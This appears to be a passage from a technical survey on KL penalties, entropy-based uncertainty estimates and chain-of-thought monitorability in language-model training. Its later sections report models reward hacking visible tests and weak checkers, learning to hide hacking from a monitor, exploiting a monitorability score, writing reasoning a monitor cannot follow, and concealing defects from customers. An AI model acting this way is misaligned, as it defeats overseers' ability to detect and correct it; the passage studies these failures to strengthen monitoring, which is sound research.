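A plausible explanation for the collapse with k3 in the reward is that k3 penalizes answers the trained model already gives less often than the reference model. If the trained model gives an answer a probability of 0.01 and the reference model gives it 0.5, k3 is about 45 whenever that answer appears. This heavy penalty makes the answer even rarer, which takes the trained model further from the reference. For the same answer, k1 is −3.9, and subtracting this negative penalty raises the reward, which correctly encourages the answer.

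Differentiating k3 gives the gradient of the opposite divergence, KL(q‖p), at each token. This still pulls the model towards the reference, which may explain why training was stable. GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning method, differentiates k3 in this way. But with a weak penalty, Qwen2.5-7B scored better with k1 in the reward than with k3, by a relative average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training task. For Llama-3.1-8B, the relative gains were 16% and 4%.

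k2 has the reverse problem. Its value is biased, but differentiating it gives the correct −2.197 in the example. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves that its gradient is unbiased when the texts come from the current model. All four combinations that Shah and colleagues tested have biased gradients when the texts come from an older version of the model, as often happens in large training runs.

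For longer texts, developers must also choose between penalising each token for its own divergence and penalising it for the divergence of everything that follows. Putting k1 in the reward does the second, which gives the true gradient for whole texts. Zhang and Ba argue that penalising each token for its own divergence works better for long reasoning. In their tests of answering questions with a search engine, a method that penalised whole texts scored 10.6% and GRPO scored 31.2%, but the two methods also differ in other ways, so the best choice for training is still open. An accurate record of the drift does not show that the penalty is working. If a program differentiates k1, for example, the recorded value is unbiased but the penalty has no effect on average.

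### How much reward a given drift can buy

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive an identity that links drift to the reward it can achieve. The model that maximises the penalised objective has a known form:

p(y) = q(y) e^(r(y)/λ) / Z

In this formula r(y) is the reward for a text, no longer the ratio of probabilities, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives ln p(y)/q(y) = r(y)/λ − ln Z. The average of the left side is KL(p‖q) over the trained model's texts and −KL(q‖p) over the reference model's. Subtracting the second average from the first removes ln Z:

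E_p[r] − E_q[r] = λ [KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)]

The best possible gain in reward is therefore λ times the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of the two divergences. In the two-answer example with λ = 1, a reward of 0 for the first answer and 2.197 for the second would turn the reference model into the trained one. The second answer's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so the average reward rises by 0.4 × 2.197 = 0.879. The two divergences are 0.511 and 0.368 nats, which also add up to 0.879.

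If the rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the two divergences are equal and the gain is σ√(2KL), so doubling the gain requires four times the KL divergence. The identity applies to the reward used in training. If that reward is a poor proxy for what people want, the model may improve less by their standards, or even get worse.

The formula for p also lets a developer predict the result of training in advance. They sample n answers from the reference model, weight each in proportion to e^(r/λ), and compare the weighted average reward with the ordinary average. The same weights give an estimate of the drift, and repeating the calculation for different values of λ estimates the highest reward available at each level of drift. Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that the reward estimates typically settled with fewer than a thousand answers per prompt, though they settled more slowly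 when λ was small.

However, the drift estimate can never exceed ln n, where n is the number of sampled answers, because it equals ln n minus the entropy of the weights. The limit is 6.9 nats with 1,000 answers and 9.2 with 10,000. If an estimate levels off near this limit, the evaluator should suspect that there are too few samples.

The researchers compared the predicted limits with real training on summarisation and on safe responses to harmful requests. Best-of-N sampling came close to the limit at every level of drift they tested. Three common training methods, PPO, GRPO and DPO, gained substantially less reward for the same drift. Two models with equal drift may therefore have gained very different amounts of reward.

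### What an estimate of drift can miss

A few texts can account for much of the divergence. Suppose one text in 1,000 turns into a long stretch of gibberish with a log-ratio of 1,000 nats. These texts add one nat to the average, but a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none of them. So even with log-probabilities from both models, an evaluator cannot certify an upper limit on the divergence without knowing how large the log-ratio can get.

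Divergence also grows with the length of the answer. At 0.01 nats per token, a 100-token answer has a divergence of 1 nat and a 1,000-token answer has 10. A model that learns to write longer answers will appear to have drifted further, even if its choice of each token has changed no more than before. Reporting the divergence per token as well shows this effect.

The choice of prompts can matter even more. If training shifts a model's answers by 50 nats on one prompt in 100 and leaves the rest unchanged, the average drift is 0.5 nats. A test with 100 random prompts has a 37% chance of missing every affected prompt, and sampling more answers to the same prompts would not help. The risk is greater if the evaluator picks only everyday questions and the change affects unusual ones.

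Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, shows that standard divergence formulas subtract nearly equal numbers, so rounding can erase a small difference between two models or create a false one. For a token with r = 1.0001, the true k3 is 5 × 10⁻⁹, but rounding r to single precision can cause an error more than ten times as large. Amos gives more accurate formulas for this case. This matters mostly at the start of training, when the two models are still nearly identical.

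We would learn little about rare behaviour from even a perfect estimate. A small divergence does limit changes in common behaviour, because the probability of any kind of output can change by at most √(KL/2). At 0.02 nats, the limit is 10 percentage points. A divergence of 6.76 nats, as in the film-review experiment, would allow a behaviour to go from one case in a million to one in two, which requires only 6.2 nats.

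Now suppose that training raises the probability of a harmful behaviour from one in a trillion to one in a million. This adds about

10⁻⁶ × ln(10⁻⁶/10⁻¹²) = 0.000014 nats

to the divergence. There is only a 1% chance that the behaviour will appear in 10,000 samples. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, an evaluator would need about three million. Even then it would not show up in the estimate of drift, because with the scatter of the film-review experiment, three million texts give a standard error of 0.002 nats, about 150 times the behaviour's contribution. But a model that answers ten million requests a day would behave this way about ten times a day. Gao and colleagues make a similar point about small, well-targeted changes, which can substantially alter a model's behaviour while using little KL. To find such behaviour, an evaluator has to look for it directly, for instance with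 prompts designed to trigger it.

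## Measuring a model's uncertainty from a few sampled answers

An evaluator can measure a model's uncertainty by asking it the same question repeatedly, but this is slow and expensive, so researchers usually work with about ten answers. That can be enough to rank questions fairly well by how likely the model is to be wrong, but it gives a poor estimate of the entropy.

### Entropy over meanings

An evaluator with access to log-probabilities can estimate the entropy of whole texts without bias by averaging −ln p(text) over sampled texts. Estimates that depend on having seen most of the possible texts do much worse. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), the estimated entropy of an open-weight model's reasoning on exam questions kept rising as the sample grew from 4 to 64 texts. Even a perfect estimate would mix uncertainty about the answer with variation in wording, because a model that is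 sure of its answer can still word it in many ways.

Semantic entropy leaves out the wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it to find confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. It works in three steps:

1. Sample about ten answers to the same question.
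2. Sort them into groups by meaning. A second language model judges whether one answer implies another, given the question. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. Estimate the probability of each group and put these probabilities into the entropy formula.

The last step has two versions. The counting version uses each group's share of the sampled answers, which makes it a plug-in estimate. The log-probability version adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group and rescales the totals to sum to 1.

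Farquhar and colleagues mention a model that, when asked what the drug sotorasib targets, sometimes named one target and sometimes another. Suppose ten answers to that question fall into four groups, and the model assigns each answer a probability of 0.8 in the first group, 0.6 in the second and 0.5 in the other two.

| Meaning | Answers | Share by counting | Share by log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
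| KRAS G12C (correct) | 6 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| KRAS G12D | 2 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| A third protein | 1 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| A fourth protein | 1 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Entropy in nats | | 1.09 | 0.94 |

The probabilities in this example are so high because Farquhar and colleagues normalise for length, averaging the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens instead of adding them up. They acknowledge that this has little theoretical justification. The normalised values are no longer probabilities, so the second version may not converge to the true entropy however many answers the evaluator samples.

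Neither version can exceed the log of the number of groups in the sample, so with ten answers the score is at most ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. Using log-probabilities does not remove this limit, because the rescaling treats the meanings in the sample as the only ones. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) found that the two versions produced almost the same shares on average and underestimated the entropy to a similar degree.

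### How far off ten answers are

McCabe and colleagues measured the error of three estimators on four sets of questions, using five open-weight models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. Nobody knows the true entropy of these models' answers, so the researchers used the log-probability version with 100 answers as a stand-in. The table gives the mean squared error for one model, Gemma-2-9B, when each estimate uses ten answers.

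| Question set | Plug-in | Chao-Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, general knowledge | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| SQuAD 2.0, general knowledge | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| POTATO, questions with several right answers | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| BioASQ, biomedicine | 1.64 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

On BioASQ, the typical error (the square root of these figures) fell from 1.28 nats to 0.88, which is still large for a score that usually lies between 0 and 2.3. The hybrid estimator had the lowest error for every model and question set.

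The hybrid is McCabe and colleagues' own variant of Chao-Shen. It estimates how many meanings the model could produce and uses that number to set how much probability to leave for unseen meanings. The number is the larger of two estimates. One is based on how many meanings appear only once. The other is a spectral count, which links the answers according to how strongly they imply each other and measures how many separate groups they form.

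For the sotorasib answers, the first estimate is 4 × 10/8 = 5 meanings. If the spectral count is no higher than 5, the hybrid and Chao-Shen both give 1.42 nats. If all ten answers had different meanings, Chao-Shen would give no result. The hybrid would give about 3.5 nats for nearly any spectral count between five and ten, whether the model had fifty possible answers or a million.

The 100-answer stand-in for the true entropy is itself an estimate. It cannot exceed ln 100 = 4.6 nats, and it also misses meanings that have not appeared, so it is probably too low for questions with many possible answers. McCabe and colleagues defend it by showing that, well before the hundredth answer, each further group of ten added little information. This is weak evidence, because a plug-in estimate levels off in any case. If all 100 answers had different meanings, the last ten would raise the estimate by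 only ln(100/90) = 0.11 nats, however large the true entropy was.

In *SENECA*, McCabe and Huang (2026) avoid this problem by testing estimators on artificial data with known entropies. They used 72 distributions, combining eight shapes with nine numbers of possible values, from 2 to 50. They drew a thousand sets of ten samples from each distribution. The table shows the average error in nats for the most even shape and the most uneven of the three power-law shapes.

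| Distribution | Plug-in | Chao-Shen | SENECA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, up to 10 values | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Even, 20 to 50 values | 1.39 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Uneven, up to 10 values | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Uneven, 20 to 50 values | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The new estimator, SENECA, had the lowest average error for all eight distributions when there were more possible values than samples. Its advantage over Chao-Shen nearly disappeared for the uneven distribution, which is probably closer to the output of a model that usually gives one answer and rarely gives a few others.

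SENECA differs from Chao-Shen in how it estimates the missing mass. It starts with a guess, scales down the observed frequencies to make room for that mass, and spreads the mass evenly over an estimated number of unseen values. It then calculates how much probability a fresh sample from this distribution would miss on average, and adjusts the guess until it matches that average. For the sotorasib answers, with one unseen meaning, this gives a missing mass of 0.13, compared with 0.20 from Good-Turing. The entropy estimate is 1.41 nats, almost the same as Chao-Shen's.

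None of these corrections helps when all ten answers agree. Suppose a model gives one answer 80% of the time and spreads the rest over many others. Ten samples have an 11% chance of all being that one answer, in which case the plug-in, Chao-Shen and SENECA estimates are all zero.

### Good rankings from biased scores

Most studies evaluate an uncertainty score by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation of wrong answers from right ones gives 1. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy with ten answers, compared with 0.691 for the entropy of whole texts and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

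Among corrected entropy estimators, greater accuracy barely changes how well they detect wrong answers. McCabe and Huang tested five, including SENECA, Chao-Shen and James-Stein, on answers from five language models to six question sets. The estimators' AUROCs differed by at most about 0.00055, although James-Stein's error was nearly three times SENECA's on evenly spread artificial data. All five did better than ordinary semantic entropy. The spectral count alone, which is not an entropy, ranked first overall, followed by the hybrid entropy and then SENECA-U, a variant that takes its number of possible meanings from the spectral count.

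AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The group sizes for ten answers can form 42 patterns, from a single group to ten separate groups, and an estimator based on counts assigns one score to each pattern. Two estimators that rank the patterns in the same order therefore have the same AUROC, however much their scores differ.

The plug-in and Chao-Shen estimators sometimes rank sets of answers differently. Ten answers that form five groups of two have a plug-in entropy of 1.61 nats, while ten that form one group of six and four single answers have 1.23. Chao-Shen reverses the order, giving 1.80 nats for the first set and 1.84 for the second, because it treats single answers as a sign that more meanings remain unseen.

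A threshold depends on the actual values of the estimates, so it may not work if the method changes. A developer who withholds answers above 1.2 nats would show the sotorasib answer when using the plug-in estimate but withhold it when using Chao-Shen. A threshold of 2.5 nats chosen with 100 samples per question would never be reached with ten.

Changing the model can cause the same problem. On HotpotQA, the plug-in estimator's typical error was 0.30 nats for Gemma-3-12B and 0.82 for Llama-3.1-8B, so the same score can correspond to different entropies in the two models. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that scores also shift with the sampling temperature, the prompt and how strictly answers are grouped. A developer should therefore choose the threshold on questions with known answers, using the same model, settings and number of samples as in deployment.

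Methods with similar AUROCs can flag different questions. Chen and colleagues compared the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain for one model, Qwen2.5-32B. The overlap they report implies that only about 24% of the questions picked by semantic entropy were also picked by the spectral count, compared with 10% expected by chance.

### Errors in the grouping

More samples reduce the sampling error, but they do not correct wrongly grouped answers. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which a model was asked when a television company launched its digital service. It answered 1998 in some samples and 1 October 1998 in others. The method put these in different groups and so wrongly classed the answer as a confabulation.

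To see how common such errors are, McCabe and colleagues had a person group 100 answers to each of 131 questions by meaning. Their automatic method agreed with the person on 85% of pairs of answers when the person found several meanings, and on 89% when the person found only one. In the second case, the method mistakenly split the other 11% of pairs.

Putting a single answer in the wrong group can noticeably inflate the entropy estimate. If ten answers all mean the same thing but the method puts one of them in a group of its own, the plug-in estimate is 0.33 nats when it should be zero. If the method keeps misplacing one answer in ten, the estimate stays at 0.33 however large the sample. Corrections for sampling error make this error larger. In the ten-answer example, the Chao-Shen estimator raises the estimate to 0.53 because it treats a group with only one answer as evidence of unseen meanings.

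McCabe and colleagues took the groups as given, so the errors in their comparison do not include this problem. The plug-in score is too low on average when the groups are perfect, but it can be too low or too high with real groups.

It is also unclear how much the grouping helps detect wrong answers. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy did much better than whole-text entropy. McCabe and colleagues ranked eleven methods on other models and found the reverse. Their version of whole-text entropy came third or fourth, and both versions of semantic entropy came between seventh and eleventh. The two studies calculated whole-text entropy differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

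### Ignorance or several right answers

A high score can also come from a question with several right answers. If a model is asked to name one component of the fire triangle and outputs heat, fuel and oxygen equally often, the entropy of its answers is 1.1 nats, even though every answer is correct.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proves that no score calculated only from the model's distribution over K answers can distinguish this case from ignorance. The score is the same whether the correct distribution matches the model's exactly or the only right answer is the one to which the model gives the lowest probability. The KL divergence from the correct distribution to the model's is zero in the first case and at least ln K in the second, because the lowest of K probabilities is at most 1/K.

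In 2024, Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed a measure that uses more than this one distribution. It tests whether the model changes its answer after seeing an earlier answer in the prompt. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) describes the procedure and adapts it to computer programs:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Add one of these answers to the prompt, ask again, and read off the probability that the model now gives to each answer. Repeat this for the other answers.
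3. Group the answers by meaning, combine the probabilities into a joint table of first and second answers, and calculate the mutual information.

Suppose a model asked for a princess in the film *Frozen* says Elsa or Anna with equal probability, whatever name is already in the prompt. The mutual information is then zero. Now suppose it names two targets for the drug sotorasib equally often overall, but repeats the one in the prompt 90% of the time. The mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. The entropy is 0.693 nats in both cases, so only the mutual information distinguishes them.

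Under one assumption, this quantity is a lower bound on the model's error. Let P be the joint distribution of the model's two answers, with P₁ and P₂ for each answer alone, and suppose that in a perfectly informed model the two answers would be independent, with distributions Q₁ and Q₂. Then

KL(P‖Q₁Q₂) = I + KL(P₁‖Q₁) + KL(P₂‖Q₂) ≥ I

The real model is therefore at least I nats away from the ideal one, where I is the true mutual information. An estimate from a few answers leaves out every pair that has not appeared. Because k meanings form k² possible pairs, the missing probability mass is usually larger for pairs than for single answers. An evaluator who ignores this missing mass can't be sure that the estimate is a lower bound on the distance between the two models.

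The assumption is also doubtful. A model that has learned about both princesses might answer Anna when the prompt contains Elsa, simply because it tends to avoid repetition. If it switches 90% of the time, the mutual information is again 0.368 nats. Tomov and colleagues call the assumptions unrealistic, citing research on how models respond when the prompt conflicts with what they have learned.

They also tested the measure on six models. For questions with several right answers, they estimated how probable each answer should be from how often Wikipedia mentions it together with the question's key terms. They defined a model's error as the KL divergence from this distribution to the model's own. For each score, the table gives the chance that it ranks two questions correctly by the model's error, as a range across the six models.

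| Score | TriviaQA, one right answer | MAQA*, several | AmbigQA*, several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Repeated prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |

Repeated prompting did no better than semantic entropy on the questions it was designed for, and on MAQA* both were close to guessing. But this definition of error is strict. A model that always says Elsa has a large error because it never mentions Anna, even though a user would never get a wrong answer.

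*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) counts any valid answer as correct. It measures how much an uncertainty score helps in deciding which answers to reject, where 0 is random rejection and 1 is perfect. With Qwen3-14B, repeated prompting scored 0.014 on ambiguous questions and semantic entropy scored 0.421. On TriviaQA, they scored 0.204 and 0.641. Tomov and colleagues found the two methods nearly equal on TriviaQA, so implementation details probably matter a good deal. But neither study found the advantage expected of repeated prompting on questions with several right answers.

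A separate predictor of whether a question is ambiguous helped more, raising semantic entropy's result on the ambiguous questions from 0.421 to 0.513. However, training it requires examples that people or another model have labelled as ambiguous.

### Consistent and wrong

A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in all ten answers. The estimated semantic entropy is then zero, which may be exactly right, because the model may never give a different answer. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not cover such errors. Chen and colleagues argue that this limits the whole family of methods, which measure whether a model's answers agree with each other but don't compare them with the facts.

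Low entropy can still be good evidence of a correct answer if the model is usually accurate. Tomov and colleagues prove a bound for questions with one right answer. Suppose a model's loss on each question is −ln of the probability it assigns to the right answer, and this loss averages 0.5 nats. Suppose also that its answer distribution has an entropy below 0.056 nats on 70% of the questions. Each of these low-entropy distributions must put at least 99% on a single answer. If that answer is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most 1%, so the loss is at least ln 100 = 4.6 nats. This can happen on at most 0.5/(4.6 × 0.7), or about 16%, of the low-entropy questions.

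The evaluator needs questions with known answers to measure that average loss. The bound also assumes that later questions resemble the test questions, and it uses the model's true entropy, which ten samples may underestimate.

Low entropy is not evidence of honesty, because a model may give the same false answer every time if it was trained to give that answer or has learned that it earns more reward. Its measured entropy would then be zero, while an honest model that is uncertain may give different answers and have high entropy. To detect deception, an evaluator has to compare the model's answers with something else, such as the facts or the answers it gives when it has no incentive to mislead.

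## Information between a model's reasoning, its actions and their results

Comparing a model's answers with each other cannot expose a model that gives the same false answer every time, but its chain of thought is another source of evidence. A monitor that reads the reasoning can predict cheating on a task if, and only if, the model reasons differently when it is about to cheat than when it is about to do the work.

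### What the reasoning has to contain

Anwar and colleagues make this precise. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output and Y the property that the monitor looks for, such as whether a program merely games its tests. They assume that Y depends only on the prompt and the output. Let δ be the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains by reading the reasoning as well as the prompt. The bound from the first section is then

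0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X))

The upper bound has a short proof:

1. An ideal monitor picks the most probable value of Y and is right with that probability. The gain is therefore the average difference between the largest probability with the reasoning and the largest probability without it.
2. The largest probabilities of two distributions differ by at most the summed absolute difference between the distributions.
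3. By Pinsker's inequality, that sum is at most √(2KL).
4. The average KL divergence between Y's distribution with the reasoning and without it is I(Y;Z|X). Because the square root is concave, the average of the roots is at most the root of the average.

Step 2 is looser than necessary. When one probability rises, the others must fall by the same total, so no single probability can rise by more than half the summed difference. The gain is therefore at most √(I/2), half the published bound. In the earlier example, half of a model's reasoning texts lead to "yes" with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1. The information is 0.368 nats, and the reasoning raises an ideal monitor's accuracy by 40 percentage points, from 50% to 90%. The published bound allows a gain of 86 points and the tighter one allows 43. At 0.02 nats, the limit falls from 20 points to 10.

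For a yes-or-no property whose two values are equally likely given the prompt, Anwar and colleagues' calculations imply that a monitor needs at least 0.08 nats of information to be right 70% of the time, 0.37 nats for 90% and 0.64 nats for 99%.

It is usually easier to measure how informative the reasoning is about the whole output. The two quantities are related by

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

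Reasoning that carries no information about the output therefore carries none about the property, but the reverse does not hold. If a model's reasoning determines only the variable names in its program, all the information is in the last term, and the reasoning does not help a monitor detect cheating.

Even information about the property itself may not improve accuracy. Suppose a model cheats in 5% of its runs on a prompt, and its reasoning shows whether the risk of cheating in a given run is 10% or zero. The reasoning has 0.036 nats of information about cheating, but the most accurate guess is "no cheating" in both cases. A developer could still use the reasoning to decide which runs to inspect.

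Real monitors also fall short of the ideal. Anwar and colleagues attribute this to two possible errors, mispredicting which output will follow the reasoning and misjudging whether a given output has the property. They expect the second error to matter more with current models. A monitor built from the same model it monitors avoids the first, at least in principle.

### Sixteen reasoning texts per prompt

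To estimate I(O;Z|X), Anwar and colleagues sample 16 pairs of reasoning and output for each prompt. They then compute the probability of every output under every reasoning text, which takes 256 evaluations. The score of output oᵢ is

Îᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [ln p(oᵢ|zᵢ,x) − ln((1/16) Σₖ p(oᵢ|zₖ,x))]

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens. The part in square brackets is InfoNCE with the model's own log-probability as the critic, so it has a cap of ln 16 = 2.77 nats, however large the true information is.

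Dividing by length keeps training from favouring long outputs, but it changes the unit from nats to nats per token. A model whose reasoning has 2 nats of information about its output scores 0.04 if it writes 50 tokens and 0.01 if it writes 200. The cap on the score also falls with length, from 0.28 for a 10-token answer to 0.014 for a 200-token program. The theorem requires a total in nats, so a per-token score can't be used in it.

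The 256 probabilities would also give the matching upper bound if the evaluator left each output's own reasoning out of the average. No one appears to have reported that bound for chains of thought. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether a low score means the reasoning is uninformative or that 16 texts were too few.

### Three tests

Anwar and colleagues tested the score during reinforcement learning on three tasks. Each had a flaw that let a model earn the reward without doing the work, which they call hacking. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the reward depended on two tests that the model could see, and a hack was a program that passed both but failed a third. On BigMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. On Lean4, the model translated mathematical statements into the proof language Lean and earned the reward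 if the result compiled, even if its meaning was wrong.

The models were 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and the monitor was a model from the same family. One group of runs rewarded only task performance. A second also rewarded the model when the monitor found no sign of hacking, and a third added the information score to both rewards. The table gives averages for the last 100 training steps. Its final column, calculated here from the hacking rate, is the accuracy of always giving the more common verdict.

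| Task and rewards | Information score | Monitor accuracy | Hacking rate | Constant verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, task only | 0.002 | 92% | 96% | 96% |
| MBPP, task and monitor | 0.004 | 28% | 72% | 72% |
| MBPP, all three | 0.030 | 89% | 12% | 88% |
| BigMath, task only | −0.116 | 32% | 99% | 99% |
| BigMath, task and monitor | −0.160 | 6% | 97% | 97% |
| BigMath, all three | 0.069 | 94% | 1% | 99% |
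| Lean4, task only | 0.019 | 16% | 85% | 85% |
| Lean4, task and monitor | 0.023 | 1% | 98% | 98% |
| Lean4, all three | 0.059 | 51% | 26% | 74% |

On two of the tasks, the score and the monitor's accuracy fell together as the model trained against the monitor. Their rank correlation over training (Spearman's, where 1 means that both put the training steps in the same order) was 0.93 on MBPP and 0.87 on BigMath. These figures somewhat overstate how closely the score tracked accuracy, because the researchers first smoothed both curves and averaged them over runs, and because any two quantities that drift in the same direction during training will have a high rank correlation. Within windows of about 500 steps, the ordinary correlation averaged 0.84 on MBPP but only 0.48 on BigMath.

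On Lean4 the score did not track the monitor. The rank correlation was 0.33 with the task reward alone, −0.10 with the monitor reward and −0.42 with all three rewards. The monitor was right 16% of the time for models trained on the task reward and 79% of the time for models trained on a corrected reward, but both ended with a score of 0.019.

Adding the score to the reward also weakened the correlation on the other two tasks, to 0.35 on MBPP and 0.04 on BigMath. Anwar and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the reasoning stayed informative despite the pressure from the monitor. A simpler explanation may be that both quantities stayed high, which left little variation to correlate. Either way, once developers have trained a model on the score, they can no longer rely on it to show how well a monitor is working.

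The MBPP results show a further problem with comparing levels. The score was lowest for the models that hacked almost every time, although the monitor judged 92% of their runs correctly. If a model hacks in 96% of runs on every prompt, its reasoning can resolve at most 0.17 nats of uncertainty about hacking. A monitor can then be accurate without using the reasoning. In eight of the nine rows, giving the same verdict every time would have been more accurate than the monitor. The theorem concerns the gain from reading the reasoning, which monitor accuracy does not measure.

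The negative scores on BigMath suggest a measurement fault. If the log-ratios for an output are averaged over the 16 reasoning texts, with each text weighted by how likely it is to produce that output, the average cannot be negative. Dividing by the output's length does not change the sign. The expected score is therefore never negative if the model that assigns the probabilities is exactly the one that wrote the outputs. The researchers sampled at a raised temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, and used separate software to compute the probabilities. A mismatch between sampling and scoring could explain the negative values, but the researchers did not investigate them.

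For these reasons the score works, at best, as a relative measure for one model on one set of prompts, with outputs of similar length. It is not comparable across models, since it was almost a hundred times lower for a DeepSeek model than for the others on the same task.

An evaluator who needs an absolute figure could measure the information about the property itself. For one prompt, the evaluator might take 16 reasoning texts, sample 20 outputs from each and count the hacks. The information about a yes-or-no property is at most 0.69 nats, which is well below the cap. The counting bias would be about 0.02 nats (15/640), and a standard correction would remove most of it. This method requires a reliable way to label the outputs, a requirement the score was designed to avoid.

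### Training on the score

Hacking fell sharply on all three tasks when the score was added to the reward (see the table). Models trained this way still solved fewer problems than models trained on a corrected reward (71% against 78% on MBPP, and 19% against 24% on BigMath). The weight on the score also needed tuning for each model. With too much weight, a smaller Qwen model wrote very simple reasoning and broken programs that had a high score.

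A model could also raise the score by copying its output into its reasoning. On Lean4, the complete output appeared in 53% of reasoning texts after training on the score, but in none after training on the corrected reward. Removing the copied passages barely changed the monitor's accuracy, so copying does not explain the benefit. The model often used the reasoning to draft its translation.

Anwar and colleagues tested whether a model would deliberately exploit the score. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on science questions and in some runs told it how the score works. A judge model rated coverage from 0 to 4, where coverage is how much of the reasoning behind the answer appears in the text.

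| Trained on | What the prompt revealed | Score | Answer copied at least twice | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Nothing | 0.051 | 4% | 3.81 |
| Score | Predictable answers earn reward | 0.064 | 55% | 3.52 |
| Score | The formula and how to exploit it | 0.058 | 26% | 3.81 |
| Task | Nothing | 0.039 | 1% | 3.82 |
| Task | The formula and how to exploit it | 0.041 | 2% | 3.85 |

The judge found open attempts to exploit the score in only about 1% of texts, and the researchers see no meaningful difference in the average score between the three prompts. But training on the score instead of the task raised it by 0.012, and telling the model that predictable answers earn reward raised it by another 0.013 while coverage fell. Without error ranges, it is hard to know how much of this is chance.

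Copying has a limited effect because the score compares each output with the other reasoning texts for the same prompt. If all 16 runs reach the same answer, repeating that answer adds nothing to the score. To raise its score by copying, a model would have to vary its answers from run to run and make each one predictable only from that run's reasoning.

A more basic weakness is that the model itself acts as the critic, so reasoning that only this model can interpret still counts as informative. An additional experiment on simple equations rewarded the model when the monitor misjudged it. In the run with by far the highest score, the monitor could not follow the model's reasoning, and the model also failed at the equations. Anwar and colleagues suggest replacing the model's probabilities with the monitor's, so that the score would measure usable information, but they did not try it.

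### A follow-up study

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, train a model to raise the score in a separate stage with no task reward, labels or monitor. Their method differs from simply maximising the average score in two ways. It concentrates on low-scoring reasoning texts by ignoring differences among the top quarter. It also limits how far the model may change which outputs follow a given reasoning text, which discourages it from giving old phrases new private meanings.

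On MBPP, they started from a model that hacked in 86% of its answers and whose monitor caught almost none of these hacks. They used eight pairs per prompt, so the cap before division by length was ln 8 = 2.08 nats. They report recall (the share of hacks the monitor flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of answers without hacks it flags) instead of overall accuracy.

| Training | Hacking rate | Fully correct | Recall | False alarms |
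|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Low scores, no limit on change | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Average score, with limit | 25.6% | 34.0% | 47.7% | 13.8% |
| Low scores, with limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

Training on the score without the limit gave the highest recall, but the monitor also falsely flagged one in five honest or merely wrong answers. Across all runs, only 132 of its 567 flags (23%) were correct, compared with 369 of 477 (77%) with the limit. A developer who has to check every flag by hand would probably prefer the monitor trained with the limit, despite its lower recall.

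Some of the false alarms are partly due to how answers were labelled. In one run that used the average score, the model often stated that it would write code only for the visible tests, but its code then failed those tests too. The monitor flagged the stated intention, but the researchers labelled the answer a non-hack because it had not earned the reward.

Longer reasoning does not explain the gain. Rewarding length produced reasoning as long as the full method's but caught only 3.9% of hacks. When the starting model wrote code from the trained models' reasoning, it solved 47.6% of the problems, compared with 12.0% when it used its own reasoning and 48.2% when the trained models wrote the code themselves. Training therefore changed what the models wrote in their reasoning but hardly changed how they turned a given text into code.

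The method also helped in other settings. In a model that had learned to conceal product defects from customers, false denials fell from 56% of the relevant conversations to 25%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of those that remained, up from 39.5% before. In a version of GPT-OSS-120B trained to reason briefly, the method recovered 56% of the loss in a judge's ratings of coverage and readability on science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. Removing the limit on change in that experiment lowered the share of correct answers from 47% to 27%.

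Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator can use only as many reasoning texts as training already produces. The number of probabilities to evaluate grows with the square of the number of texts, so raising the cap to 4.16 nats would take 64 texts and 4,096 evaluations per prompt. Agents that act over many steps would require even more computation.

The score is more convincing as a training target than as a measurement, because a training target does not need to be accurate as long as raising it tends to make the reasoning more revealing. This holds only if developers restrain the training and judge the result by a separate measure, such as recall and false alarms on labelled cases.

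### Empowerment as channel capacity

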